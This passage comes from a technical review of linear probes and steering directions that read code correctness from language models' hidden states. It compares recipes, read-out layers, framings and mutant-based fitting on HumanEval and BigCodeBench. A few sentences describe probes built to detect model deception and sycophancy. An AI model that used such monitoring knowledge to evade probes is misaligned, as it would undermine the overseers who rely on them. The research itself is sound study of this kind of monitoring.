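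Researchers sometimes exclude tokens for the same reason. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs in which the model was told to be honest or deceptive. They read only the tokens of the model's reply, because the label could be inferred from the instruction. For another probe, they removed formatting tokens, which had diluted the average because they made up 53% of each training example and were identical in both classes.

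How easily a property can be read from a model's activations depends on the layer. In a 30-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues could distinguish prompts asking for an immediate answer from prompts asking the model to take its time with perfect accuracy after the first layer. Their accuracy in identifying the intended audience, a researcher or a five-year-old, started at 64% and rose to 99% by layer 31. A probe that succeeds at the first layer may be doing little more than recognising words in the prompt.

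### Comparing directions and comparing scores

The usual way to compare two directions *a* and *b* is their cosine:

cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It depends only on the two vectors, not on where actual programs lie, so two directions could have a low cosine because they differ along axes on which programs barely vary.

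The correlation between the two scores does take the programs into account. Among programs of the same class, it is

correlation = (*a* · *Sb*) / √((*a* · *Sa*) (*b* · *Sb*))

where *S* is again the within-class covariance. A correlation near 1 means that the two directions put the programs of that class in almost the same order.

Suppose the average correct program differs from the average incorrect one by (1, 0.1), which is the mean-difference direction. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.001. The difference in the second number is ten times smaller than in the first, but its standard deviation is about 32 times smaller. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the covariance-corrected direction, (1, 100).

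If each class's scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(*g* / (√2 × *s*)), where *g* is the gap between the two classes' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation within a class and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table leaves out the division by the direction's length, which doesn't affect the AUC.

| | Mean difference | Covariance-corrected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0.1) | (1, 100) |
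| Gap between average scores | 1.01 | 11 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.99 |

These directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. They also rank the programs quite differently, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores within a class. Both come from the same data about the same two classes, but the recipes give different weight to scatter. The low cosine reflects that difference and is not evidence that the correctness information is unstable.

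Pooling the two classes would raise the correlation to 0.53, because both probes tend to give correct programs higher scores. Accuracy already measures that gap between classes, so correlations within a class better show whether two probes score individual programs similarly.

Cosine and score correlation can also differ widely. With the same variances, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but their within-class correlation is 0.996 because hardly any variation lies along the second axis. If the second variance were 100 instead, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) would have a cosine of 0.96 but a correlation of only 0.32, because even a small tilt towards a very noisy axis would substantially reorder the scores.

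### Do successful probes point the same way?

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found very low cosines in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. They studied prompts in which a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, such as when one asks for structured data and the other for plain prose. They used the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow.

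The three recipes were a mean difference, a covariance-corrected probe and a logistic regression. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and the corrected probe, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic probe, and 0.296 between the corrected and logistic probes. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.012. So the mean difference was barely closer to the corrected probe than a random vector would be, while the corrected and logistic probes clearly overlapped.

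The value can be this low even when two probes start from the same class averages. Correcting for covariance never rotates the mean difference by more than 90 degrees, but the rotation can come very close to 90 degrees if some variances are thousands of times larger than others.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe their probes as equally accurate, but the best accuracies were 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.97 for the corrected probe and 0.92 for logistic regression. These figures average the accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the type and direction of the conflict and the style of the instructions reached 0.80. The mean difference beat that classifier by only 1 percentage point, while the corrected probe beat it by 17. The two methods' directions could differ because they mostly track different things.

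The layer also varies along with the method, since the three accuracies come from layers 14, 26 and 20 respectively. A flat boundary has only one perpendicular axis, so the three directions can't all be perpendicular to the same separating boundary, as the researchers describe them, and the probes must have different boundaries. These boundaries could still sort most prompts the same way, but how often the probes disagree on individual prompts can't be determined from cosines and overall accuracies.

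Bajwa and Poesio varied both the method and the read-out location, again in a Llama-3.1-8B model. They used mean differences and logistic regression, each on the last token and on an average over tokens, and added a logistic probe that learns how much weight to give each token. They applied these five probes to deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

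Logistic regression was the better probe for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the worse one for sycophancy. The best read-out location and layer also changed with the behaviour and the data. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data, and their example pairs differed in construction as well as subject. The deception pairs shared every word of the reply, the high-stakes pairs shared a situation but not its wording, and the sycophancy pairs had different replies to the same claim. A mean difference cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common, so it could benefit more from some of these designs than from others.

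Sometimes the choice of direction matters less. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well 36 datasets separated into two classes along a mean difference, an LDA direction and a logistic direction. The directions differed, but the degree of separation along any of them predicted how reliably steering would work. The three methods were interchangeable for comparing datasets in this way, but they might still choose different programs from the same four candidates.

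### How repeatable is a single direction?

A low cosine between the directions from two recipes is hard to interpret without knowing how much each recipe's direction varies with the examples used to fit it. Split-half reliability measures this by randomly dividing the examples into two halves, fitting a direction to each with the same recipe, and computing the cosine between them.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on mean differences for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair. Directions fitted to just 8 stories per side already separated new stories well, with median AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions fitted to separate sets of 8 stories per side had cosines of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUC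 rose to between 0.985 and 0.997, and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. Directions fitted to separate halves of the full set had cosines of 0.994 to 0.995.

A direction can therefore classify well with much less data than it needs to become stable. Its random errors are spread over thousands of dimensions, and most of them add little noise to each score. If two independent estimates have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about √0.43 ≈ 0.66 with the direction that unlimited data would give. That can be enough to separate two classes that are far apart.

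The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for comparisons between recipes. If recipes fitted to independent examples have split-half cosines of *r*₁ and *r*₂ at the sample size in use, then

observed cosine ≈ underlying cosine × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

For example, if the reliabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, an observed cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an underlying cosine of about 0.71. The two recipes usually use the same examples, in which case their errors are not independent and the formula does not hold exactly. Each recipe must still agree closely with itself before disagreement between the two can support strong conclusions.

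For a mean difference, the noise should shrink in proportion to the number of pairs, *n*, which gives a reliability of *n* / (*n* + *k*) for some constant *k*. With *k* chosen to match the cosines at 8 stories, this formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues observed. At 15 pairs, the number Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used for fitting on HumanEval, it predicts only 0.55 to 0.62. This is an illustration, since programs could be more or less variable than stories and the 2025 study used PCA rather than a mean difference. But it suggests that two directions from the same recipe could look substantially different just because they came from different sets of 15 tasks.

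Noise can also make directions look independent, because probes that have learned mostly noise will be nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues found that the logistic probes for their six framings were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model, and concluded that the six properties were structurally independent. But the result held equally for their smallest model, where the probes averaged 63% accuracy and one was at chance. Split-half checks could show which near-zero cosines reflect directions that really differ.

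Scherbakov and colleagues also varied the prompt around the stories. In Qwen3-8B, directions from different formats agreed closely, with an average cosine mostly between 0.92 and 0.97. But the test was easy to pass, because they read only the story's tokens and added the same wording to both sides of each pair, so its effect could largely cancel. The function framing for code has no such safeguard.

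### Matching the comparison to the question

Accuracy is the right measure of whether a recipe works on a particular test, but similar accuracies are weak evidence that two recipes found the same thing, because their directions can still make different mistakes. Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three sets of examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the directions had accuracies of 55.0, 58.9 and 58.2% on a benchmark. Zou and colleagues took these similar results as evidence of a consistent internal concept of truth.

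Two directions can have the same selection accuracy and still choose different programs. Suppose each picks the correct program out of four on half of the tasks. They might make the same choice on every task, or on none if each succeeds exactly where the other fails. If their successes and errors were independent, they would agree on about a third of tasks, with both choosing the correct program on 25% and the same incorrect one on about 8%.

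The cosine measures only how closely the two recipes' vectors align. That is relevant to the claim that correctness has a single stable direction, provided that both vectors come from the same layer and read-out location and that each recipe is repeatable. It also matters for steering, which uses the vector itself. For ranking programs, a low cosine alone doesn't show that anything important has changed.

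Comparing scores shows whether two recipes rate the same programs similarly. This works across layers, tokens and framings, where a cosine would be meaningless, and it can also compare a direction with a neural network such as Openia. For code, scores should be compared within a task, for instance by counting how often two recipes select the same candidate or by correlating their scores for several failing attempts. Across tasks, two scores could agree because both are higher on easy problems. Even within a task, two directions that both give longer programs higher scores would agree closely without either containing any information about correctness.

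## How much does the result change when the recipe changes?

Changing the recipe can more than double a correctness direction's accuracy. On HumanEval, Mistral's selection accuracy ranged from 30% to 65% across recipes, with the same tasks and candidate programs. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues found this in August 2026 by rerunning the 2025 experiment with every usable combination of several settings. They compared accuracies, not cosines or individual scores, but a large gap in accuracy limits how often two recipes can choose the same program. If one direction picks a correct program on 65% of tasks and another on 30%, they must choose different programs on at least 35% of tasks.

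### The settings

The study kept the four models, the two benchmarks and most of the data from 2025. It varied the construction method (PCA or mean difference), the read-out location (the last token or the average over the program's tokens), the framing used for fitting (neutral, concept or function), the framing used for testing (neutral or concept) and the source of the contrast pairs (the test benchmark itself or one of two outside sources). With two benchmarks and four models, this gives

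2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations

A third of the configurations (192) fit and test the direction on the same benchmark. The results below come from these in-distribution configurations, with 24 recipes for each pair of model and benchmark.

Three fitting framings and two testing framings make six combinations. The function framing can be used only for fitting, because its instruction would reveal the label during testing. Giving every candidate the same instruction would avoid this leak, but the researchers did not include that variant. They always selected the layer using the framing they would later test with.

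Across all recipes and models, selection accuracy averaged 52% on BigCodeBench and 50% on HumanEval, about twice what guessing would give. So the signal does not depend on one particular recipe, although some recipes barely detect it, and nearly half of the recipes tested on Mistral scored below 35% on HumanEval.

### Where to read the hidden states

The read-out location that did better on one benchmark did worse on the other. The table gives selection accuracy in percent, from the lowest of the four models to the highest. The arrow separates the framing used for fitting from the framing used for testing.

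| Method and framing | BigCodeBench, last token | BigCodeBench, average | HumanEval, last token | HumanEval, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, neutral → neutral | 48–54 | 71–77 | 65–75 | 50–64 |
| PCA, function → neutral | 36–39 | 61–66 | 64–69 | 44–63 |
| PCA, concept → concept | 56–63 | 59–63 | 34–56 | 34–59 |

With a neutral mean difference, averaging over the program beat using the last token by around 20 points on BigCodeBench, and no model's accuracy fell below 71%. On HumanEval, the last token did better. The second row shows the same reversal with PCA, so the reversal isn't specific to one construction method.

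In the third row, the location makes little difference. Under the concept framing, the last token ends a sentence about the amount of correctness in the code, so the model might gather information about the whole program there. That would explain why the last token catches up with the average on BigCodeBench, but not why the concept framing does so badly on HumanEval.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Program length alone would produce the opposite result, because BigCodeBench's solutions are more than twice as long as HumanEval's, and averaging dilutes the effect of a single bug more in a longer program. Averaging succeeds on BigCodeBench, which suggests that the signal there comes from a property of the whole program, such as how it uses libraries or who wrote it.

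The two benchmarks also differ in the number of fitting pairs, the strength of the models that wrote the failing attempts and the selection of tasks. Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal.

### Mean difference against PCA

The construction method is the only setting where the same choice did best on both benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, the mean difference beat PCA in nearly every comparison that held the other settings fixed. For example, when both used concept framing throughout and the last token, the mean difference scored 63 to 69% and PCA 56 to 63%.

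The mean difference's advantage over PCA was less consistent on HumanEval. For Qwen, the mean difference beat PCA in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging 65% against 58%. For OpenCoder, each method did better in six comparisons, and both averaged 54% at the last token. The mean difference is a sensible default because it did better on average, but it did not do better for every model and setting.

That average fits the weakness of centred PCA described earlier, but it doesn't show that the mean difference isolates correctness any better.

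### Splitting the variation between the settings

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues measured how much each setting mattered using analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among the factors that might explain it. For example, if averaging over the program gave 70% on BigCodeBench and 50% on HumanEval, while using the last token gave 50% on BigCodeBench and 70% on HumanEval, the overall mean would be 60%. Each of the four results would be 10 points from the mean, so their squared deviations would add up to 400.

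Both locations average 60%, so knowing only the location does not help to predict a result. The location has no main effect, which is the effect a factor has by itself when everything else is averaged out. The benchmark has no main effect either. But knowing both predicts every result exactly, so the entire spread comes from an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Each term's share of the spread is called η² (eta squared):

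η² = sum of squares explained by the term / total sum of squares

In the example, η² is 0 for the location, 0 for the benchmark and 1 for their interaction. On BigCodeBench alone, however, the location would explain all the variance. Pooling the benchmarks makes the location look irrelevant because its opposite effects on them cancel.

The real results follow a similar pattern. The analysis has six factors (method, location, fitting framing, testing framing, benchmark and model), which give 63 terms when counted singly and in every combination. Across both benchmarks, the read-out location explains less than 1% of the variance by itself but 12% in combination with the benchmark. The three-way combination of location, testing framing and benchmark explains another 11%. The combination of fitting framing and testing framing explains the most, at 15%, followed by the model at 14%.

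Together, the terms that involve the benchmark account for 47% of the variance. This total is weak evidence that the benchmark matters, because 32 of the 63 terms involve it and would account for about half of the variance on average if the 192 results were random numbers. The individual terms are better evidence. The combination of location and benchmark accounts for 12% of the variance, compared with about 0.5% expected from random numbers.

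Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues then analysed each benchmark separately. The table gives the main shares, with the better setting in brackets.

| Term | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out location | 20% (average) | 6% (last token) |
| Construction method | 14% (mean difference) | 3% (mean difference) |
| Fitting framing | 5% (concept) | 1% (function) |
| Testing framing | under 1% | 20% (neutral) |
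| Model | 11% | 51% (Qwen) |
| Fitting × testing framing | 26% | 7% |
| Location × testing framing | 15% | 8% |

On BigCodeBench, the fitting and testing framings have to be chosen together. A mean difference fitted with the concept framing and read at the last token scored 63 to 69% when tested with the concept framing, but 37 to 55% when tested with the neutral one. On HumanEval, testing with the neutral framing was usually better, whichever framing was used for fitting.

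The interaction may occur because instructions can change how a model represents the text after them. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports that a linear probe could identify the category of instruction in a prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. But the overall arrangement of the hidden states changed only at certain layers. A direction could therefore transfer between framings at some layers and fail at others.

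### Do the models need different recipes?

The model's 51% share on HumanEval is a main effect, so it shows that some models had higher accuracy than others overall, not that each model needs its own recipe. The share also depends on which models the study included, and would shrink without Qwen.

According to the detailed results from Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, the best recipes reached 64.7% for Mistral, 66.8% for OpenCoder and 79.4% for Qwen. They write that the best configuration per model ranges from 42% for Mistral to 62% for Qwen, but those figures match the two models' averages over all 24 recipes.

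The best recipe differed by model. Mistral did best with function fitting at the last token, OpenCoder with function fitting averaged over the program, and Qwen with concept fitting at the last token, all with a mean difference and neutral testing. But a mean difference with neutral framing throughout, read at the last token, came within 5 points of each model's best result, scoring 64.6% for Mistral, 65.4% for OpenCoder and 74.5% for Qwen.

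Choosing the recipe on the wrong benchmark can lower the score much more. The recipe that scored highest for every model on BigCodeBench was a neutral mean difference averaged over the program. On HumanEval, it scored 15 points below the best recipe for Mistral and 21 points below the best for Qwen. For these models, the main difficulty is knowing which recipe suits the programs being tested.

### The 2025 recipe in the new study

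The new study includes the original recipe, which takes a PCA direction from the last token, fitted with the neutral framing and tested with the concept framing. The table shows this recipe's lower accuracy on BigCodeBench beside the published figures. The last column shows the result when only the fitting framing changes, from neutral to concept.

| Model | Published in 2025 | Same recipe in 2026 | With concept fitting |
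|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1 | 42.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen | 54.4 | 40.8 | 60.1 |
| CodeLlama | 50.3 | 40.5 | 56.2 |
| OpenCoder | 56.3 | 39.6 | 62.6 |

Differences between random splits are unlikely to explain this gap of almost 17 points. OpenCoder's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.1 points over ten splits in both studies, so each average should be uncertain by only a couple of points. On HumanEval, the accuracies of the three code models fell less, by 2 to 7 points.

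Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues report reproducing the 2025 results but give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the switch from plain text to structured prompts explains the gap. Their neutral prompts use each model's chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

The reproduction is compatible with the lower results if the researchers ran it with the old prompts and then switched to the new ones. In that case, a formatting change that was not among the settings they varied lowered the BigCodeBench results by 8 to 17 points. If they ran the reproduction with the new prompts, the main results contradict it. Publishing the reproduced accuracies and the prompts behind them would show which explanation is right.

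Formatting could have such an effect. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template without changing the content of the prompt lowered accuracy on math questions for all six models tested. That experiment measured the models' answers, not probes on their hidden states. Formatting could affect a probe more directly if the probe reads the last token. If the template adds markers after the program, the last token is a marker under the neutral framing but part of a sentence about correctness under the concept framing. A direction fitted under one framing might then not work under the other.

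On BigCodeBench, concept fitting added 16 to 23 points, more than making up for the loss. On HumanEval, the change that helped was instead switching the testing framing from concept to neutral, which raised accuracy from 56.0 to 68.9% for Qwen, from 34.5 to 66.5% for CodeLlama and from 42.2 to 65.5% for OpenCoder. The 2025 recipe therefore understated how well a simple direction can pick the correct program in these tests.

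This sensitivity makes it hard to compare studies that use the same method under different prompts. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests a PCA direction beside logistic probes, but reads both from the last token of a prompt that asks the model to judge the program. It also builds its pairs from passing and failing candidates. A poor PCA score under this recipe would not show that the 2025 recipe fails.

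### What choosing a layer costs

Accuracy depends on the layer even when every other setting is fixed. The figures so far are validation-selected, meaning they use the layer that did best on the validation tasks. Best-layer accuracy is the upper bound, and the gap between it and these figures is the accuracy lost to imperfect layer selection.

Averaged over all mean-difference recipes and models, validation-selected accuracy was 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval. Best-layer accuracy was 61.6% and 61.7%, respectively. The accuracy a user would get therefore differs by almost 4 points between the benchmarks, but is nearly the same when the best layer is known.

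HumanEval's smaller validation sets probably account for part of this. Suppose one layer ranks 80% of all possible pairs correctly and another 70%. If their errors are independent, the worse layer will tie with or beat the better one about a third of the time on 15 validation pairs, but only about a sixth of the time on 46. Choosing among around 30 layers makes it more likely that a poor one will score well by chance.

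The gap also overstates the best layer's advantage. With 121 test tasks, an accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about 4 points. Choosing the highest of some 30 results favours layers that scored well on those tasks by chance, so some of the advantage would disappear on new tasks.

Layer selection had a smaller effect in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026), which fitted logistic probes to models that write all tokens in parallel and refine them over many steps. Chiu and Liu first chose the best layer and part of the output using the same data they used for evaluation. When they made that choice on separate data, the AUC fell by 0.01 on average and 0.07 at most across four kinds of task, including programming. The best AUC varied by less than 0.02 whether they averaged the hidden states over one, two or four regions of the output.

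Chiu and Liu's probes had more data, with 257 programming tasks and at least as many examples of every other kind of task. They also used an easier measure. On the programming tasks, the AUC was already about 0.75 before the models had started refining their output, which Chiu and Liu attribute largely to the difficulty of the prompt. A probe could detect prompt difficulty even at a poorly chosen layer, but that signal could still be useless for choosing between four programs for the same task.

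### Letting the probe choose

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues recommend the mean difference, with the location and framing selected on validation tasks for each model and benchmark. They also recommend reporting accuracy across the whole sweep, including the accuracy lost in selecting a layer, instead of a single headline figure.

This advice would be hard to follow with so few validation tasks. In a 32-layer model, 24 recipes and 33 sets of hidden states give 792 candidates, but 15 validation pairs allow only 16 different scores. Many candidates would tie, and the winner might be chosen by luck. The study doesn't test this full procedure, because it uses the validation tasks to select only the layer and reports each recipe separately. Its highest accuracies are therefore the best of 24 results on the test tasks, and a user should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

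AutoProbe automates the choice of where to read a model's internal state. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), who also developed Openia, introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* after finding that the best place to read varied between models. When they trained probes on MBPP programs and tested them on HumanEval, the last token of the whole output worked best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, while the last token of the code itself worked best for CodeLlama. For Magicoder, the last token's F1-score was 40% higher at the final layer than at the first, but for DeepSeek-Coder it hardly changed with depth.

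AutoProbe collects hidden states from several layers at the first and last tokens of the output and the first and last tokens of the code. It learns an importance score for each hidden state, averages the states using those scores as weights, and passes the result to a classifier. Vu and colleagues report that it outperformed fixed read-outs on six code models. The largest improvements they report are 18% higher accuracy than Openia when judging security, and 111% for functional correctness as programs become more complex.

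More flexible probes do not always help. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), compared probes on single tokens with methods that select informative tokens or process a whole sequence of hidden states. Four open models wrote the test programs for LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The single-token probes did best, with an AUC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and the more elaborate methods brought no consistent gains.

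The two results could both be right if most of the benefit comes from finding a good layer. AutoProbe can choose between layers, while Klassert varied the tokens but always read the last layer.

Neither system, however, shows what its probe responds to. AutoProbe can give weight to the first output token, where a signal can only forecast success, so its accuracy may come partly from forecasting and partly from judging the code, in proportions that vary by model. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues say that choosing the read-out per model "sidesteps" the question of how much a poor choice hurts performance. This approach also leaves open whether the recipes chosen for different models measure the same property.

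Tuning for accuracy favours whatever separates the examples best, whether or not that is correctness. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate, but their accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source benchmark, number of answer options and response length. The researchers conclude that the probes had detected task format.

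Their test cannot quite prove that, because each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Removing every trace of the benchmark would also remove any real difference in reasoning. Perfect accuracy was uninformative because a probe could achieve it by recognising either the benchmark or the type of reasoning. The four-program tests have the same problem with authorship, so a recipe tuned on them might be better at detecting bugs or better at recognising who wrote the program.

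## Does the signal track the bug, or something else that differs between the programs?

Two programs for the same task usually differ in more than whether they work. They can also differ in length, style, algorithm and author. If one of these properties correlates with correctness, it is a confound, and a direction could identify the correct program by tracking that property instead of the bug. Researchers can check for this by fitting a direction to pairs that differ only in the bug, or by testing it on programs where the confound does not predict correctness.

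### What differs within a pair

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues use the two programs for HumanEval/121 to show how much can differ besides the bug. The incorrect program starts at the wrong position, but it also keeps a running total inside a loop, while the canonical solution is a single list comprehension. The variable names and the test for odd numbers also differ (`% 2 != 0` in one program and `%2==1` in the other).

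Differences in algorithm or naming vary from task to task, so averaging partly cancels them. It doesn't remove the difference in authorship, because in every benchmark pair from 2025 only the incorrect program came from a language model. The table compares the programs that the two studies by Ribeiro and his co-workers used for fitting or testing.

| Programs | Source of the correct one | Source of the incorrect one | Does the source reveal which is correct? |
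|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Benchmark | Three small models | Yes |
| BigCodeBench | Benchmark | Three strong models | Yes |
| MBPP+ | Benchmark | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Synthetic tasks | Llama-3.2-11B | Llama-3.2-11B | No |
| Mutants | Benchmark | Benchmark, with one edit | No |
| Rewritten mutants | Benchmark | Mutant restyled by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Possibly |
| A model's own attempts | Model under study | Model under study | No |

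Neither study includes length among its baselines, so we don't know how often the longest or shortest of the four candidates is the correct one. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this check on a probe that ranks answers in five domains, including coding. Always choosing the longest answer succeeded 26% of the time and always choosing the shortest succeeded 23% of the time, both below the 28% expected from guessing, so length could not explain that probe's accuracy of up to 64%. Computing the same two success rates for HumanEval and BigCodeBench would take minutes.

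### Inserting one bug into a correct program

To isolate the bug, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues wrote a generator that creates incorrect programs by making one small edit to a correct canonical solution. Each edit follows one of 20 rules called mutation operators. Six of the rules change arithmetic, comparisons and similar operations, for example by turning `a + b` into `a - b`. Five change variables and constants. The other nine change the program's logic or control flow, for example by deleting a statement, replacing a condition with `True` or returning `None`.

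In HumanEval/121, changing `idx%2==0` to `idx%2==1` would make the canonical solution add up values in odd positions. The edited program would return 1 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, as the model-written program does, but would differ from the canonical solution by a single character.

The generator checks types before it edits. It won't replace the plus sign between two strings with a minus sign, because the program would crash. It found at least one possible edit in 1,135 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and 143 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. The most common edit was deleting a statement on BigCodeBench (about 31%) and changing a constant on HumanEval (about 27%).

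Some edits don't change what a program does, so the researchers ran every mutant on the benchmark's tests and kept only those that failed. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

They then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code model, to rewrite each mutant without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. Because a rewrite can accidentally fix the bug or add another, they reran the tests and kept a rewritten mutant only if it failed in exactly the same way as the original. That left 9,585 rewritten mutants from 593 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,262 from 66 HumanEval tasks, equal to about 34% and 28% of the number of original mutants.

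For fitting, they paired each canonical solution with one of its mutants, which was more likely to be chosen if its type of edit was common. They split the tasks in the same proportions as before. The main results use the mean difference and are averaged over the read-out locations, framings and models.

### Good at spotting mutants, poor at choosing programs

The researchers tested each direction on mutants from new tasks and on the same four-candidate questions as before. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" directions come from the usual pairs of canonical solutions and failing attempts.

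| Direction and test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on mutants, tested on new mutants | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| Fitted on mutants, tested on four candidates | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Same, with the layer chosen on benchmark pairs | 32.9 | 48.6 |
| Same, at the best layer | 36.8 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary, tested on four candidates | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary, at the best layer | 61.6 | 61.7 |

The figures in the first row are not directly comparable with the rest. The test on new mutants keeps one mutant per task, so each question seems to offer only two programs, and guessing would score 50% instead of 25%. If each question had three mutants and the comparisons were independent, accuracies of 83.3% and 71.6% would fall to about 58% and 37%. The real figures would probably be somewhat higher, because a canonical solution with a high score tends to score above all its mutants. The directions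 clearly capture something about mutants, but less on HumanEval than the raw percentage suggests.

On BigCodeBench, the mutant direction did not help choose between the four candidates. Its accuracy was 19.6%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and all four models scored below 25%. Too little data probably doesn't explain this, because the mutant direction was fitted on more than 100 tasks and the ordinary direction on only 46. On HumanEval, the mutant direction scored only 5.2 points below the ordinary one.

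Part of the 37-point gap on BigCodeBench comes from the choice of layer. The layer that best separates canonical solutions from mutants is often poor for ranking the candidates. When Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues chose the layer using ordinary BigCodeBench pairs, accuracy rose by 13 points to 32.9%, leaving a gap of about 24 points. On HumanEval, the same change added only 1 point.

Even those 13 points are hard to interpret. The pairs used to choose the layer contrast the benchmark's programs with model-written ones, so this procedure favours any layer where the mutant direction gives the benchmark's programs higher scores, for any reason. The chosen layer could be better for detecting bugs or just for telling who wrote the program.

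The construction method and the number of mutants made little difference to accuracy on the four candidates. With PCA instead of the mean difference, and with every available mutant instead of one per task, it stayed between 19 and 20% on BigCodeBench and between 45 and 48% on HumanEval. Using every mutant raised the mean difference's accuracy on new HumanEval mutants from 71.6 to 78.4%, but added less than half a percentage point on the four candidates.

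### What the rewritten mutants test

Adding the rewritten mutants to the fitting pairs barely changed accuracy on the four candidates, which went from 19.6 to 19.0% on BigCodeBench and from 47.6 to 48.5% on HumanEval. This comparison is uninformative on BigCodeBench, because two directions that both perform at chance will have similar accuracy regardless of the rewrites' effect. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues therefore rely on four comparisons in which accuracy was mostly well above chance. In these, the rewrites changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Qwen gained no advantage, although it belongs to the same family as the model that did the rewriting.

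They conclude that the direction doesn't seem to depend on surface features such as variable names, but this holds only for the direction fitted on mutants. A mutant has the same names, layout and algorithm as the canonical solution, so these pairs contain hardly any difference in style for the direction to capture. Ordinary pairs do differ in style, but nobody rewrote the programs in those pairs.

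A more direct test would restyle the correct programs and failing attempts in the ordinary pairs and check whether the ordinary direction still ranks them in the same order. Work on medical questions suggests that style can affect a correctness signal without accounting for all of it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the register, for example from textbook prose to another style, lowered the AUC of a probe for factual correctness by about 0.10.

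### Why might a direction fitted on mutants fail?

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the programs used for fitting and those used for testing. A mutant is a damaged copy of the canonical solution, while a failing attempt is an independent program that may use another algorithm or reflect a misunderstanding of the task. They argue that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. They take the null result for the rewritten mutants as further support, since adding variety in style did not close the gap.

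They also acknowledge that their generator checks types but not realism, so the inserted bugs may not resemble the mistakes programmers and models make. They cite earlier work in which bug detectors trained on artificial bugs did poorly on real ones. Having a language model insert the bugs might help. Kassem and colleagues did this for HumanEval and BigCodeBench and released 1,217 pairs, but Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because some of the labels are wrong.

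Another possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that a direction fitted on mutants gives higher scores to code that the model assigns a higher likelihood. This could happen because mechanical edits can leave odd-looking code, such as a condition that is always true or a variable that is never used. On BigCodeBench, favoring likely code would lower the direction's accuracy, because token likelihood picked the canonical solution only about 5% of the time. This would explain why the direction scored slightly below chance there for all four models.

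The HumanEval results are compatible with this idea. Token likelihood was more accurate for Qwen and OpenCoder (about 37% each) than for Mistral and CodeLlama (21% each). The mutant direction was also more accurate for Qwen and OpenCoder (61% and 53%) than for Mistral and CodeLlama (39% and 38%). But four models are too few to establish a relationship, and Qwen and OpenCoder might instead be better at recognising bugs. Correlating the direction's scores with token likelihood, program by program, would show how closely the two are related.

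If the mutant direction does track predictability, its failure on BigCodeBench is not evidence about what the ordinary direction tracks. The authorship explanation relies partly on that failure, so it would then have less support.

### Could the direction be recognising the author?

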